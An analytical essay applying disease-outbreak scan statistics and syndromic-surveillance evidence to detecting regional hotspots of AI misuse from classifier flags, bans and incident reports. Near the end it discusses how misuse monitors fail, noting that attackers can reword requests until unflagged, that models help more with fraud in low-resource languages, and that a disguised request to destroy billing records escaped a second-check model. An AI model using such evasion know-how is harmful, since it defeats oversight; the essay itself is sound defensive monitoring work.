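*Maximum linkage space-time permutation scan statistics for disease outbreak detection* (Costa and Kulldorff, 2014) defines the recurrence interval as the length of time in which one signal at least as strong as the one observed would be expected if there were no real clusters. This is an average, so some periods of that length will have several such signals and others none. Statisticians have argued about whether to adjust the *p*-value for the previous days' scans. Kulldorff and Kleinman recommend leaving it unadjusted and reporting recurrence intervals, and Mathes and colleagues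 followed their advice.

The correction accounts for testing many windows in one scan, but not for running many scans. New and colleagues report that New York uses the program for 35 diseases. At a threshold of 100 days, chance alone could produce a signal about every three days across all 35, although rare diseases produce fewer. A provider that scanned separately for fraud, malware and 18 other kinds of misuse could expect a chance signal every five days at the same threshold.

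### Missed rises and false clusters

The permutation scan can't detect a hotspot that has always been there. If a region produces 200 flags a day throughout the 30 days, its expected count is 200 a day, even if you would expect only 20 from its number of users. A region scores high only if its share of the flags changes. Levin-Rector and colleagues note that a cluster can appear in an area with fewer cases than its neighbours, if the area's count is falling more slowly than theirs.

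Health agencies often want this adjustment. Cooper, Smith and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking the spatial diffusion of influenza and norovirus using telehealth data*, studied calls to England's telephone health line and found that some areas called more than six times as often as others. Comparing calls with population would have flagged the same areas week after week, so they chose the permutation method. For misuse, though, a permanent hotspot may be the most important thing to find, and this method would never flag a city where fraudsters have worked at a steady pace for a year.

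A past outbreak can hide a new one for the same reason. Suppose the region in the worked example had an earlier burst of misuse and so accounts for 900 of the 30,000 flags instead of 600. Its expected count for the last two days rises to 60, and the log likelihood ratio for 75 flags falls from 12.2 to 1.7. Levin-Rector and colleagues recommend removing major past outbreaks from the baseline.

The method also adjusts for a rise that happens everywhere at once. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Christmas week, when doctors' surgeries are closed. If calls about vomiting double in every area, no area's share changes and the scan finds no cluster. Kulldorff and colleagues therefore see the scan as a complement to methods that follow the citywide total. A provider could also run C2 or Holt-Winters smoothing on its total number of flags.

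Because the method works with shares, a fall elsewhere can look like a local rise. Levin-Rector and colleagues describe a neighbourhood that normally has 3% of New York's cases and suddenly has 10%. A small cluster probably means an outbreak, but a large one may mean that cases fell in the rest of the city. Local population growth can also create a false cluster. Cooper and colleagues considered this negligible in England over a single year, but the number of people using an AI system in a region can double in a month.

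Some places also have their own weekly pattern. A pharmacy that sells more on Sundays because its neighbours are closed could cause a signal every Sunday. To prevent this, New York shuffles dates only among cases from the same day of the week and calculates expected counts separately for each of the seven days.

Gaps in the data may be the most common source of false clusters. When New York first tried the method, it produced several highly significant signals caused by previously unnoticed gaps, where hospitals' data were missing or incomplete. In the worked example, suppose a logging fault loses the first 20 days of a region's flags, and the region then has its normal 20 flags a day for the last 10 days. Its total is 200 instead of 600, so the expected count for the last two days is about 13.5. The normal 40 flags for those two days now have a log likelihood ratio of about 17, higher than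 the real outbreak had.

New York dealt with the gaps by removing data. If a hospital had sent nothing for the past seven days, the department left it out of the analysis. If data were missing only from the earlier baseline, it dropped the affected days for every hospital. The department now also scans for unusually low counts to find laboratories that have stopped reporting. A provider could use the same check to find a region or product where its misuse classifier has stopped working.

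Duplicate records and wrong addresses also cause false clusters. Levin-Rector and colleagues advise investigators to read the list of cases behind each signal before acting on it.

### Accounts in place of areas

The formula for the expected count works for any set of groups, so a provider could use account cohorts in place of areas. In New York, Levin-Rector and colleagues did something similar for salmonella by replacing the map with made-up coordinates for each serotype, or strain. The scan could then find a strain that was rising by more than the usual summer increase in salmonella, even if its patients were spread across the city.

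Map distance also determines which areas the program may combine into one cluster. For accounts, the program needs some other measure of closeness. It could use a network in which two accounts are neighbours if they share, for example, a payment card or a server. It could also compare behaviour and count accounts as close if they send nearly identical requests. Even for diseases, distance is sometimes a poor guide. New and colleagues point out that hepatitis C can spread among people who inject drugs in widely separated communities.

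Costa and Kulldorff adapted the scan to work on a network. It starts with a single area and repeatedly adds the area with the most links to those already in the cluster. If several are tied, it adds the one that gives the highest likelihood ratio. When the cluster reaches a maximum size, the scan starts again from the next area, until it has started from every area. In their test, the links came from shared borders, main roads and nearest neighbours, but they suggest that social networks or similarity in income could also be used. If the scan started from accounts instead, it would build up a fraud ring by adding linked cards and servers one at a time.

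The rule about links prevents a common problem with flexible shapes. If the program just added whichever area raised the score most, it would join places with high counts all over the map through thin connections, producing shapes that Costa and Kulldorff compare to an octopus. Takahashi and colleagues limit the shapes differently, allowing any connected group of areas within a starting area's 20 nearest neighbours. This suits long, narrow outbreaks that circles fit badly, such as one that follows a river.

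Scanning for clusters with flexible shapes takes more computing time. Costa and Kulldorff's scan of 206 areas with 999 shuffles took 24 seconds with ordinary cylinders and eight minutes with clusters that could change shape from day to day. They reduced the time by stopping early when the first shuffles showed that a cluster was unremarkable. A provider with millions of accounts would probably have to group them into cohorts before running a scan.

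A monitoring system would also have to define in advance what counts as a link between accounts. Levin-Rector and colleagues warn against repeating a scan with different maximum cluster sizes, because the *p*-values are no longer valid if someone tries several settings and picks one. The same applies if an analyst links accounts by payment card, then by server, then by writing style, and reports whichever version produces a cluster.

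New accounts pose a harder problem that doesn't arise with zip codes. Suppose a cohort signed up two days ago and has since produced 40 of the 30,000 flags in the same data set. It had no flags in the first 28 days, so its expected count for the last two is only 2.7, and its log likelihood ratio is about 71. Almost any large group of new accounts would set off the same kind of alarm, including the customers of a legitimate company that had just started using the model.

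To avoid this, the provider could compare flagged conversations with unflagged ones from the same accounts. SaTScan's Bernoulli model is designed for this kind of data, and Levin-Rector and colleagues suggest it for diseases where testing varies a lot between places and over time. It compares positive tests with negative ones, so an area doesn't appear as a cluster just because more people there were tested. Similarly, a new cohort would stand out only if an unusually high share of its conversations were flagged. The model can also detect hotspots that have always been there, if the user leaves off the adjustment for differences between places. But it needs a denominator, which a provider can get from its own logs but is generally unavailable to outsiders.

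## What disease surveillance has caught early and what it has missed

The best evidence that a scan can find a serious outbreak before people do comes from New York, whose health department has run the permutation scan every day since February 2014. Greene, Peterson and colleagues (2016) describe the first 20 months in *Daily Reportable Disease Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection, New York City, New York, USA*. This time the department applied the method to reports of 35 notifiable diseases instead of emergency department complaints. Each report includes a diagnosis and a home address, so the program can place the patient in one of 2,216 census tracts, which are much smaller than zip codes.

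The program counts every report straight away, even if investigators later rule the case out. Waiting for confirmation would take days. Excluding only the cases already ruled out would cause false alarms, because staff have finished checking the older reports in the baseline but not the recent ones.

### Outbreaks that New York found early

On Friday 17 July 2015, the scan flagged eight cases of Legionnaires' disease over eight days, centred in the South Bronx. Legionnaires' disease is a severe pneumonia caught by breathing in contaminated water droplets. Chance alone would be expected to produce a cluster this strong about once every 500 days. Staff who investigate individual cases noticed the rise independently on Monday 20 July, and a local nurse phoned the health department about it the next day. The outbreak became the second largest community outbreak of the disease in US history, with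 138 cases and 16 deaths, according to *Simulation of Legionnaires' disease prospective spatiotemporal cluster detection, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, USA* (Orkis, Peterson and colleagues, 2018). Investigators traced it to a hotel's cooling tower.

The scan therefore detected the outbreak three days before the staff did, though two of those days were a weekend. Nobody has estimated how many infections the earlier detection prevented, and an outbreak of this size would have been found without the scan.

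An outbreak of shigellosis, a contagious diarrhoeal disease, is better evidence that the scan can find something people would miss. It began among observant Jewish families in Brooklyn in late October 2014, and the scan flagged it on 14 November, when there were nine cases. The department doesn't routinely investigate individual shigellosis reports, so nobody was looking for a pattern. Staff then visited schools, daycare centres and health fairs to promote handwashing, and the outbreak subsided by mid-March. Shigellosis recurs in cycles in this community, so it is hard to know whether the visits shortened the outbreak.

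The workload was modest: with a threshold of 100 days, the scans produced 28 separate signals in a year, about a third of them for Legionnaires' disease. Chance alone could in theory have produced nearly 130, but many of the diseases are rare, and Greene and colleagues counted each cluster once, however many days it lasted. A threshold of 30 days would have produced 70 signals a year, and a threshold of one year, 18.

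Some signals were real clusters that needed no response, so investigators still have to find out whether an unlikely cluster matters. One giardiasis cluster with the maximum recurrence interval of 1,000 days consisted of six members of one household who had caught the parasite on a trip abroad. The department also took no action when six men who lived close together got amebiasis, another intestinal infection, because none of them handled food or worked in daycare.

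New York's system had a similar success ten years later. On Friday 25 July 2025, it flagged eight positive tests for Legionnaires' disease in Central Harlem, all from patients living within a circle of 1 km radius. *Outbreak of Legionnaires' Disease Associated with Cooling Tower Systems in Central Harlem* (McGibbon, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff confirmed five of the eight within hours and began an outbreak investigation the same day. By Monday they had taken water samples from 43 cooling tower systems.

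They could move this quickly because the city had made owners register their cooling towers after the 2015 outbreak. Forty-two of the 43 towers were on the register. Staff found the last one because they knew of a new building in the neighbourhood. It was one of two towers whose bacteria closely matched the patients'. Even with this response, 118 people fell ill and seven died. Legionnaires' disease can take two weeks to appear, so some of the later patients had probably breathed in the bacteria before the scan flagged anything.

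### Places with fewer cases

The same method did badly in most other places where researchers tested it on Legionnaires' disease. *Multistate analysis of prospective Legionnaires' disease cluster detection using SaTScan, 2011–2015* (Edens, Alden and colleagues, 2019) simulated a scan for every day from 2012 to 2015, using data from five whole US states and parts of five others. The scans produced 39 signals, none of which matched any of the 36 clusters that health departments had investigated.

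The scan could not have found 19 of those 36 clusters. In 14, people had caught the disease while travelling, for example at the same hotel, but the data contained only their home addresses. In the other five, the cases were too far apart for the scan's 90-day limit. One cluster in Oregon had four cases in three years. The scan could have found the other 17 but missed them too, probably because they were so small. Half of the 36 had only two cases.

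Most of the 39 signals may have occurred by chance. Edens and colleagues used a loose threshold of *p* < 0.05, at which daily scans of ten areas over four years could produce up to 730 chance signals. Only seven of the 39 had a recurrence interval above 100 days. When they scanned all five years of data together, they found no significant clusters. But nobody could investigate the signals afterward, so some might have been real outbreaks that the health departments missed.

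The comparison also somewhat understates the scan's usefulness. Health departments had found the 36 clusters by other means, often because patients named the same hotel or hospital. A scan is most useful when patients have no obvious link, and clusters found without a scan will include few such cases.

New York differs from these areas mainly in having more cases, closer together. It had 434 cases a year in 305 square miles, while the ten areas had about 505 a year combined. In New Mexico, the median was ten. Edens and colleagues suggest that the scan works best in a dense city with many cases and many possible sources, where staff struggle to tell whether nearby patients are connected. Where the disease is rare, people will notice a sharp rise without a scan, and a cluster of two or three cases is too small for the scan to detect.

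Orkis and colleagues ran their test in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which falls between these extremes. It includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people. They added three artificial outbreaks, each modelled on a real one, to the county's 2016 records. The times in the table are counted from the report of each outbreak's third case, and the threshold was 100 days.

| Artificial outbreak | Cases | Duration | Time until the scan found it |
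|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower, fast | 50 | 38 days | 5 days |
| Cooling tower, slower | 84 | 82 days | 33 or 38 days, depending on settings |
| Drinking water, small and slow | 10 | 163 days | Never |

How quickly the scan found an outbreak depended more on how fast cases accumulated than on how many there were. It took over a month to find the largest outbreak, of 84 cases, because the cases built up gradually. Even the quick detection may have limited value, since the county had only 90 cases in all of 2016 and staff would probably have noticed 50 more in five weeks without the scan. In New York, about 45 cases in five weeks would be normal.

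The third simulation was based on a real outbreak, which New Jersey's health department found without a scan after people in neighbouring apartment buildings for the elderly fell ill. For small clusters like this, a simple rule can work better than a scan. New York also automatically checks for two or more Legionnaires' patients with the same address within a year. Levin-Rector and colleagues recommend collecting work addresses as well, to catch outbreaks among people infected away from home.

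New Jersey later began weekly scans of its own. Gleason and Ross (2022), in *Development and Evaluation of Statewide Prospective Spatiotemporal Legionellosis Cluster Surveillance, New Jersey*, report three notable clusters in 2019. The largest began with ten cases in Union County and grew to 21, and five of the patients died. The patients lived in 15 municipalities, many with a health department that could see only its own cases. At most three people fell ill in any week, so no single department had much reason for concern. The scan combined the cases, and its results helped state investigators persuade their managers to commit more resources. The investigators never proved where the bacteria came from, but they had several suspect water devices treated and saw no further cases after the investigation.

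Another cluster, in Morris County, led investigators to a hardware store that six patients had visited. The store had been running a display hot tub since January. The scan flagged the cluster on 26 June, four days after the tub had stopped running, so the alert helped identify the source but came too late to stop the exposure. The third cluster had only three cases and a recurrence interval of at most 175 days, and Gleason and Ross think it may have been a false alarm. They also accept that the department might have found all three clusters without the scan, though perhaps later.

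A study that ignores reporting delays can make a scan look better than it would be in practice. New and colleagues simulated a scan of hepatitis C in California for a single day in August 2022 and found a known outbreak one day after its second case. They dated cases by the earliest available date, such as the start of symptoms, but a real scan would have to wait for the reports. They also chose the day because they knew an outbreak was under way, so the test can't show how often the scan would raise false alarms.

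### Complaints in emergency departments

New York's other system, which tracks complaints in emergency departments, has a much weaker record. Mathes and colleagues tested ten detection methods by adding artificial outbreaks to two years of the city's real data, one outbreak per test. They compared the methods' *sensitivity* (the share of outbreaks detected) at a *specificity* of 95%, meaning that each method raised no alarm on 95% of days without an outbreak.

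The best method for citywide counts, Holt-Winters smoothing, found 19% of the outbreaks. Among the methods that search by zip code, a purely spatial scan found 3% and the space–time permutation scan found none. In a breakdown by outbreak size, the detection rate for Holt-Winters ranged from 30% for small one-day spikes to 95% for large ones, though these figures are hard to reconcile with the overall 19%. The local outbreaks were mostly tiny, adding an average of two patients a day to each affected zip code, where four was normal.

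Fewer than 7% of each method's alerts were true alarms, a share called the *positive predictive value*. The design of the test kept this share low. Each test covered 730 days and contained one artificial outbreak. At a specificity of 95%, a method raises a false alarm on about 36 of the ordinary days, so even a method that caught every one-day outbreak would have a positive predictive value below 3%. Mathes and colleagues also counted alerts for any real outbreaks in the data as false alarms. But most days outside the test have no outbreak either, so a system run at this setting would still raise a false alarm about every three weeks for each series of counts.

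The same department got good results when it ran the permutation scan on disease reports and none when it used complaints, probably because the data differ. New York normally has about 1.2 reported cases of Legionnaires' disease a day, so the eight cases in the South Bronx were nearly as many as the whole city would expect in eight days. In the emergency data, the same eight patients would have been among roughly 6,300 people with respiratory complaints. An automatic flag on an AI conversation is more like a complaint than a laboratory result, because it marks possible misuse that nobody has checked. A provider that scans raw flags should expect results closer to those of the emergency system.

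*Enhanced automated detection of outbreaks of a rare antimicrobial-resistant bacterial species* also found strong signals in laboratory results from 15 Japanese hospitals. One version of its scan found clusters in all 15, and the permutation version found them in nine.

A Dutch study is more encouraging about data without laboratory confirmation. In *Syndromic Surveillance for Local Outbreaks of Lower-Respiratory Infections* (2010), van den Wijngaard, van Asten and colleagues scanned about 290,000 hospital admissions for pneumonia and similar illnesses between 1999 and 2006, across more than 4,000 postcode areas. They tested whether the scan would find the country's two largest outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease without raising too many false alarms.

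In 1999, 188 people caught Legionnaires' disease at a flower show, and a daily scan would have detected the outbreak two days before the national alarm. In 2006, a cooling tower in Amsterdam infected 30 people, and the scan would have detected that outbreak three days after the alarm. A weekly scan would have been too late to give warning of either outbreak, signalling two days after the alarm in 1999 and eight days after it in 2006.

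There were 35 clusters, about five a year. Twenty-one coincided with local waves of influenza or of RSV, a common respiratory virus that mainly affects small children. One was a registration error, in which a single patient appeared under 28 different identifiers. Eleven had no clear cause, and van den Wijngaard and colleagues think some may have been unnoticed outbreaks. A health department could probably investigate five clusters a year. But the researchers used diagnoses recorded over a patient's whole hospital stay and assumed doctors could have classified the illness on the day of admission. The Netherlands also had no system for collecting the data in real time, so a working version would probably have been slower.

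The reported positive predictive value of systems in use varies widely. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (Zhang, 2026) lists 5.6% for a network of villagers who reported possible Ebola cases in Sierra Leone and 95.3% for an electronic warning system in Yemen. Its pooled estimate is 36% (confidence interval 14% to 66%), but an average of such different systems means little. The review has other weaknesses. One person selected all the studies, and a table cites "Conversation History", apparently left over from a chatbot.

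### Contaminated water

Early detection should be particularly valuable when drinking water is contaminated, because a single source can make thousands of people ill and closing it stops the outbreak. Hyllestad, Amato and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks*, found 18 studies of such surveillance and no conclusive evidence that it works. In studies of past outbreaks, sensitivity was below 50% wherever the researchers reported it. For example, Kirian and colleagues found that monitoring pharmacy sales in San Francisco had a sensitivity of 4% to 14%. Ziemann and colleagues tested emergency data in four European countries and detected one of 147 confirmed outbreaks of stomach illness.

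Simulations gave better results, with sensitivities above 70% in several studies, although one reported sensitivity as low as 24%. Their results depend heavily on how many sick people they assume will appear in the data. Cooper and colleagues calculated that England's telephone health line would have had a 4% chance of detecting an outbreak of the parasite cryptosporidium if one in 20 patients called, and a 72% chance if nine in ten did. AI providers face a similar uncertainty because they don't know what share of misuse their classifiers flag.

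One of the best simulation results came from France, where Mouly and colleagues tested a detection method using prescription records for stomach illness, which cover about 98% of the population. The method found 73% of the simulated outbreaks, and more than 90% of its alerts were correct.

The largest potential gain in the review comes from Skellefteå in northern Sweden, where contaminated water made about 18,500 people ill. Bjelkmar and colleagues grouped calls to the national health line by the area each waterworks supplied, and found a difference between areas about two and a half months before the authorities detected the outbreak. They estimate that acting on it could have limited the outbreak to about 2,300 cases. This is a best case, because it assumes that nobody would have fallen ill after the warning. The researchers also already knew which town and symptoms to look at. Grouping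 calls by waterworks probably helped too, because people who share a water supply share the risk, which isn't necessarily true of people who share a postcode.

### Epidemics that affect whole countries

Syndromic surveillance has a better record with large epidemics. *Meeting the International Health Regulations (2005) surveillance core capacity requirements* (Ziemann, Rosenkötter and colleagues, 2015) compared European systems during the 2009 influenza pandemic. On average, the systems detected the start or peak of the pandemic about half a week before traditional surveillance. Belgian records of absence from work were two and a half weeks ahead, while data from a Spanish emergency department were a week behind.

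The average tends to overstate the lead, because it uses each system's best result when researchers measured the lead in several ways. But it leaves out the extra days that traditional surveillance loses to slow reporting. In Britain, some local analyses also detected the start of the pandemic in certain regions before national analyses did.

More recent studies of stomach illness report similar or longer leads. *Establishing and validating syndromic surveillance of gastrointestinal infections using routine emergency department data* finds that German emergency visits ran about one week ahead of laboratory reports. The researchers expect the system to help with medium and large outbreaks. *Syndromic surveillance systems to detect outbreaks of gastroenteritis in high-income countries* (Mutawalli, Dyda and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten studies of pharmacy sales, telephone health lines, web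 searches and school absences. Several reported leads of around two weeks, but many of these leads were for seasonal waves, such as winter norovirus, rather than outbreaks in single towns.

A system that finds nothing can also be useful. When volcanic ash from Iceland covered much of Europe in April 2010, only syndromic surveillance could measure its effect on health. England's syndromic system found no increase in illness linked to the ash, and the public had the first results a day after the eruption began. But Ziemann and colleagues conclude that syndromic surveillance isn't suited to local events with few cases.

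### How the time gained is lost

An early signal saves time only if someone acts on it. In a study of New York's emergency system, reviewed by Hyllestad and colleagues, Balter and colleagues found that when a signal gave too little information to start an investigation, staff often waited to see whether it continued the next day. This used up the time the system was meant to save. By contrast, staff in Central Harlem had the names of eight patients who had tested positive and could check them within hours.

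Slow reporting can delay detection even longer. In 2011, a dangerous strain of *E. coli* spread in northern Germany for about two weeks before the authorities noticed. Ziemann and colleagues attribute this mainly to the time information took to pass from local to regional and national offices. Germany then had emergency departments report bloody diarrhoea daily by fax or email, starting eight days after the national disease control centre learned of the first cluster.

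Few studies record what happened after a signal. None of the ten that Mutawalli and colleagues reviewed gave a positive predictive value, and nine reported no public health response. The tenth covered a Japanese system that tracks absences from schools and nurseries. Its signals led health officials to make 70 phone calls about stomach illness, and the researchers counted 67 outbreaks as prevented because no cluster followed. The study had no comparison group of schools with similar absences that received no call, so it is impossible to tell how many of those outbreaks would have happened without the calls.

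## What counts as a case of AI misuse

New York's scan found outbreaks in reports of diagnosed diseases but none of the artificial outbreaks that researchers added to emergency department complaints. An AI provider's choice of what to count may therefore matter more than its choice of statistic. Records of AI misuse range from automatic flags, which appear within seconds, to police reports, which may come months later.

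### From flags to police reports

The earliest record is usually a flag from a classifier, a program trained to recognise possible misuse. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company runs several classifiers at once, each for a particular kind of violation, while people use Claude. It also accepts reports from users and takes action against accounts.

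A flag is like a symptom, and a ban after an investigation is closer to a positive test. A victim's report to the police, like a hospital admission or a death, comes after the harm has happened. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Signal | Counterpart in disease surveillance | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flag | Complaint at an emergency department | Seconds | Mostly false if misuse is rare |
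| User report | Call to a telephone health line | Hours to days | Many people don't report |
| Ban after investigation | Positive laboratory test | Days to months | Depends on the provider's rules and staff |
| Public incident report | News story about an outbreak | Days to months | Favours dramatic cases |
| Police or victim report | Hospital admission or death | Weeks to months | The victim may not know that AI played a part |

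A laboratory test can show both that a patient is infected and what with, but few records of AI misuse establish both the harm and its cause. A provider knows that someone used its model but seldom learns whether anyone was harmed, while police and journalists know about the harm but often can't tell whether AI was involved. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*).

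The count also depends on who does the labelling. Between 2023 and 2025, staff at NCMEC labelled more than 158,000 images and videos in CyberTipline reports as AI-generated. The companies that submitted the reports had labelled only about 11,000.

Bans involve more considered judgement than flags, but their number depends heavily on company policy. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, 690,000 in the next half-year and 1.45 million in the one after. Misuse is unlikely to have followed the same path. Early editions of Anthropic's published figures mention only its usage policy as grounds for a ban. The January 2026 edition adds its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on supported countries, so the totals may not be comparable.

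Appeals don't show how many bans were mistaken. In the second half of 2025, banned users filed 52,000 appeals and won 1,700, or about 3%. But users appealed fewer than 4% of bans. Fraudsters with other accounts have little reason to appeal, and some innocent users probably leave without appealing.

Police data can be more local than the published totals. The FBI's annual report has no state table for AI-related complaints, but its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) gives state figures on separate web pages. One state's page lists 191 victims of AI-related crime and 57 suspects. Counting cases by the victim's address therefore gives that state more than three times as many as counting by the suspect's.

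### How false flags hide a hotspot

Flags are the only one of these signals that is both immediate and plentiful, which suits them to fast monitoring, but even a good classifier produces mostly false flags when misuse is rare. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a small classifier, built at the AI company Reflection AI, that detects misuse by reading a language model's internal activity as the model works. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of benign sessions in a validation set. In a separate test, it caught 93.1% of harmful "chunks" (single requests, actions or explanations within a session) and flagged 5.44% of benign sessions.

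Suppose a provider's detector catches 93.1% of misuse sessions and flags 5% of benign ones. This example treats both figures as rates per session, although Alfano and colleagues measured the 93.1% on chunks. Suppose also that 1 session in 1,000 is misuse, a rate chosen only to show what happens when misuse is rare. The table shows the flags from 100,000 sessions in one region, before and after a tenfold rise in misuse.

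| | Normal | Misuse up tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse sessions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Real flags | 93 | 931 |
| False flags | 4,995 | 4,950 |
| All flags | 5,088 | 5,881 |
| Share of flags that are real | 1.8% | 15.8% |

Misuse is ten times as common, but the number of flags rises by only 16%. In the earlier example of an area with about 50 flags a day, and so about 1,000 sessions, the count would rise from 51 to 59. That is about one standard deviation, so nobody would notice. In an area 100 times as busy, chance variation would be small enough for a 16% rise to stand out, but it could have many other causes, including the day of the week.

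Test results can make a detector look much better than this because test sets contain so much misuse. In the Reflection AI test, 2,828 of the 6,282 sessions included something harmful. With that mix, about 93% of flags would be correct, compared with 2% in the example. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) make the same point about benchmarks in general in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They add that a company can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of benign traffic.

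False positives can overwhelm a national count. Amazon's reports about its training data made up most of the AI-linked CyberTipline total for 2025. After human review, Amazon confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 images and videos it had reported and retracted the other 99.6% as false positives. Even the confirmed ones came from the public web, so they don't show that anyone had misused an AI system.

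Outsiders had little chance of working this out. A researcher at Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, realised early that Amazon's first 380,000 reports might not represent 380,000 AI-generated images. After a Bloomberg story, the researcher concluded that every report concerned a known image of real abuse, which was also wrong.

### What a second check changes

Alfano and colleagues note that companies often pair a fast detector with a slower, more accurate one that checks only what the first flags. Suppose, again using invented rates, that the second detector confirms 90% of real flags and dismisses 99% of false ones. In a normal period, 84 real flags and 50 false ones would remain from 100,000 sessions, or 134 in total. After the tenfold rise in misuse, the total would be 887, or 6.6 times as many.

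Confirmed flags in the small area would rise from about 1.3 a day to 9. Chance alone would produce 9 or more on about one day in 90,000, so a scan would easily detect the increase. The provider would need to run the expensive check on only about 5% of its sessions.

A provider that can't check every flag could check a random sample from each region. In the example, about 2 in 100 flags are normally real, compared with 16 in 100 after the rise. The share of real flags therefore shows the hotspot much more clearly than the number of flags does.

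All of this depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. In one simulated session, a user asked a model to destroy a company's billing records and described the job as routine offboarding. Reflection AI's detector flagged the request, but Kimi K3, a general language model that Alfano and colleagues used for comparison, did not. As a second check, Kimi K3 would have wrongly dismissed the request. Human review also takes time, and Amazon had sent its million reports to NCMEC before it found out they were wrong.

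### Why flags move when misuse does not

A provider can change the number of flags by adjusting its classifier. When Alfano and colleagues ran their detector on 3,217 benign coding sessions, it flagged 0.09% at a stricter threshold and 0.56% at a looser one, about six times as many. The permutation scan would still work if a provider loosened its threshold everywhere at once, because each region's share of the flags would stay roughly the same. But if the provider started with one country, that country would look like a hotspot.

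A security course could have a similar effect. At the looser threshold, the detector flagged 5.73% of 750 harmless requests about computer security, ten times the rate for ordinary coding sessions. Suppose a region has 10,000 benign coding sessions a day, which produce 56 false flags. If a new university course turns 1,000 of those sessions into security exercises, and the detector flags them at 5.73%, the region's daily total of false flags nearly doubles to 108. Unlike a new classifier, the course affects only one place, so a scan would report a cluster. An investigator who read the conversations would quickly see that the course had caused it.

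New products can raise the number of flags by making sessions longer. The detector checks a session continuously, so each additional step is another chance for a false alarm. If a provider launches a tool that works on a task for hours, flags per session may rise even if misuse is no more common than before.

Language is another source of error. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) summarises research which found that AI models tend to be less safe in languages with little training data, and more likely to help with fraud or bomb-making. Classifiers built from the same models may well share this weakness. A region where many people speak such a language could then have a lot of misuse but few flags. Classifiers could also make the opposite error and flag harmless phrases as dangerous.

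The number of flags can even fall because misuse has become more skilful. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Reflection AI's model, the detector cut the share of attempts that succeeded without a flag from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacking program had received no feedback from the detector. Real attackers could keep rewording their requests until they were no longer flagged, and on a chart the drop in flags would look like a drop in misuse.

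### Uneven watching

Even if every flag were correct, the number of confirmed cases would depend on where investigators looked. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, 2017) models this problem mathematically to explain why crime-prediction software can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Officers find crimes where they patrol, the software treats those crimes as evidence that the area is dangerous, and it sends more officers there.

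The same could happen to a provider. Suppose two regions have equal amounts of misuse, and each hour of investigation uncovers two cases. After a tip, the provider spends 60 hours a week on the northern region and 40 on the southern one, so it records 120 cases in the north and 80 in the south. If it divides each following week's hours in proportion to the previous week's cases, the split will stay at 60 to 40, even though the regions have equal misuse. If it instead moves ten hours a week to whichever region has more cases, the south will get no hours by the fifth week and will appear to have no misuse.

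Reports from the public can weaken the loop, because people report crimes whether or not the police are nearby, but Ensign finds that they can't remove it entirely. Such reports may help even less with AI misuse, since no bystander sees someone ask a chatbot to write malware.

Ensign also shows that changing the data that go into the software can stop the loop and let it learn the true crime rate. A provider could make a simple correction by dividing the cases by the hours of investigation, which gives both regions in the example two cases an hour. It could also reserve some hours for conversations chosen at random from every region.

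*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the explanation that similar mathematics works for earthquakes but not for crime because there are seismographs everywhere. A classifier that runs on every conversation at the same threshold is more like a network of seismographs than a police patrol. Uneven monitoring therefore affects flags less than it affects bans and published case studies, which depend on investigators and the tips they receive. The permutation scan also offers some protection, because if a provider has always watched one region closely, only a change in that attention would look like a cluster.

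### Public incident databases

People outside AI companies mostly have to rely on news reports to find cases of misuse. Volunteers submit stories to the AI Incident Database, and editors combine those about the same event. The OECD runs a larger database that gathers and sorts news stories automatically. Booth reports that malicious uses of AI recorded in the AI Incident Database have risen eightfold since 2022. One of the database's editors told Booth that greater media attention partly explains the overall rise in incidents, and that the news covers only a fraction of the harm.

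*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps between a harm and its appearance in a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. If half of the remaining cases passed each step, fewer than 2% would reach the database.

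Two groups tried in 2026 to get more out of these databases with methods from epidemiology. One was Abraham and colleagues, whose comparison with California's official records of self-driving car collisions found almost no agreement. They used rules based on the level and trend of incidents to assign each month to one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". They did this once with the AI Incident Database and once with the official collisions, over 85 months. The two versions put 15.3% of months in the same phase, when chance alone would give 9.7%. The kappa of 0.062 comes from these two figures:

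(15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) ≈ 0.062

The database never had more than four incidents in a month and had none in 54% of the months, while California recorded up to 22 collisions in a month. Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction to test whether the news was late. The correlation remained weak, at 0.199 or less.

Experts who read the incidents reportedly do better than the statistics and can identify some of the changes visible in the official data. But these experts were the researchers themselves, who knew the industry's history and had the official data, which weakens the evidence. A fair test would use experts who hadn't seen that data.

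Mengesha and colleagues instead estimated harm separately from *exposure*, the opportunities for harm to occur. Their main example is chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it. This is a failure of the system rather than misuse by its user, but the counting problems are similar. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for American cases and estimate how many harmful conversations each entry represented. The estimated total was 2 conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

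Almost all of that increase came from two of the 12 matching entries in 2025. One covered OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The other assessed chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. Neither described thousands of known victims. OpenAI's number measures exposure, because it counts people who might receive a harmful answer rather than people who did. After removing such entries and duplicates from their OECD results by hand, Mengesha and colleagues had one case left in 2024 and three in 2025. They counted those three as four harms.

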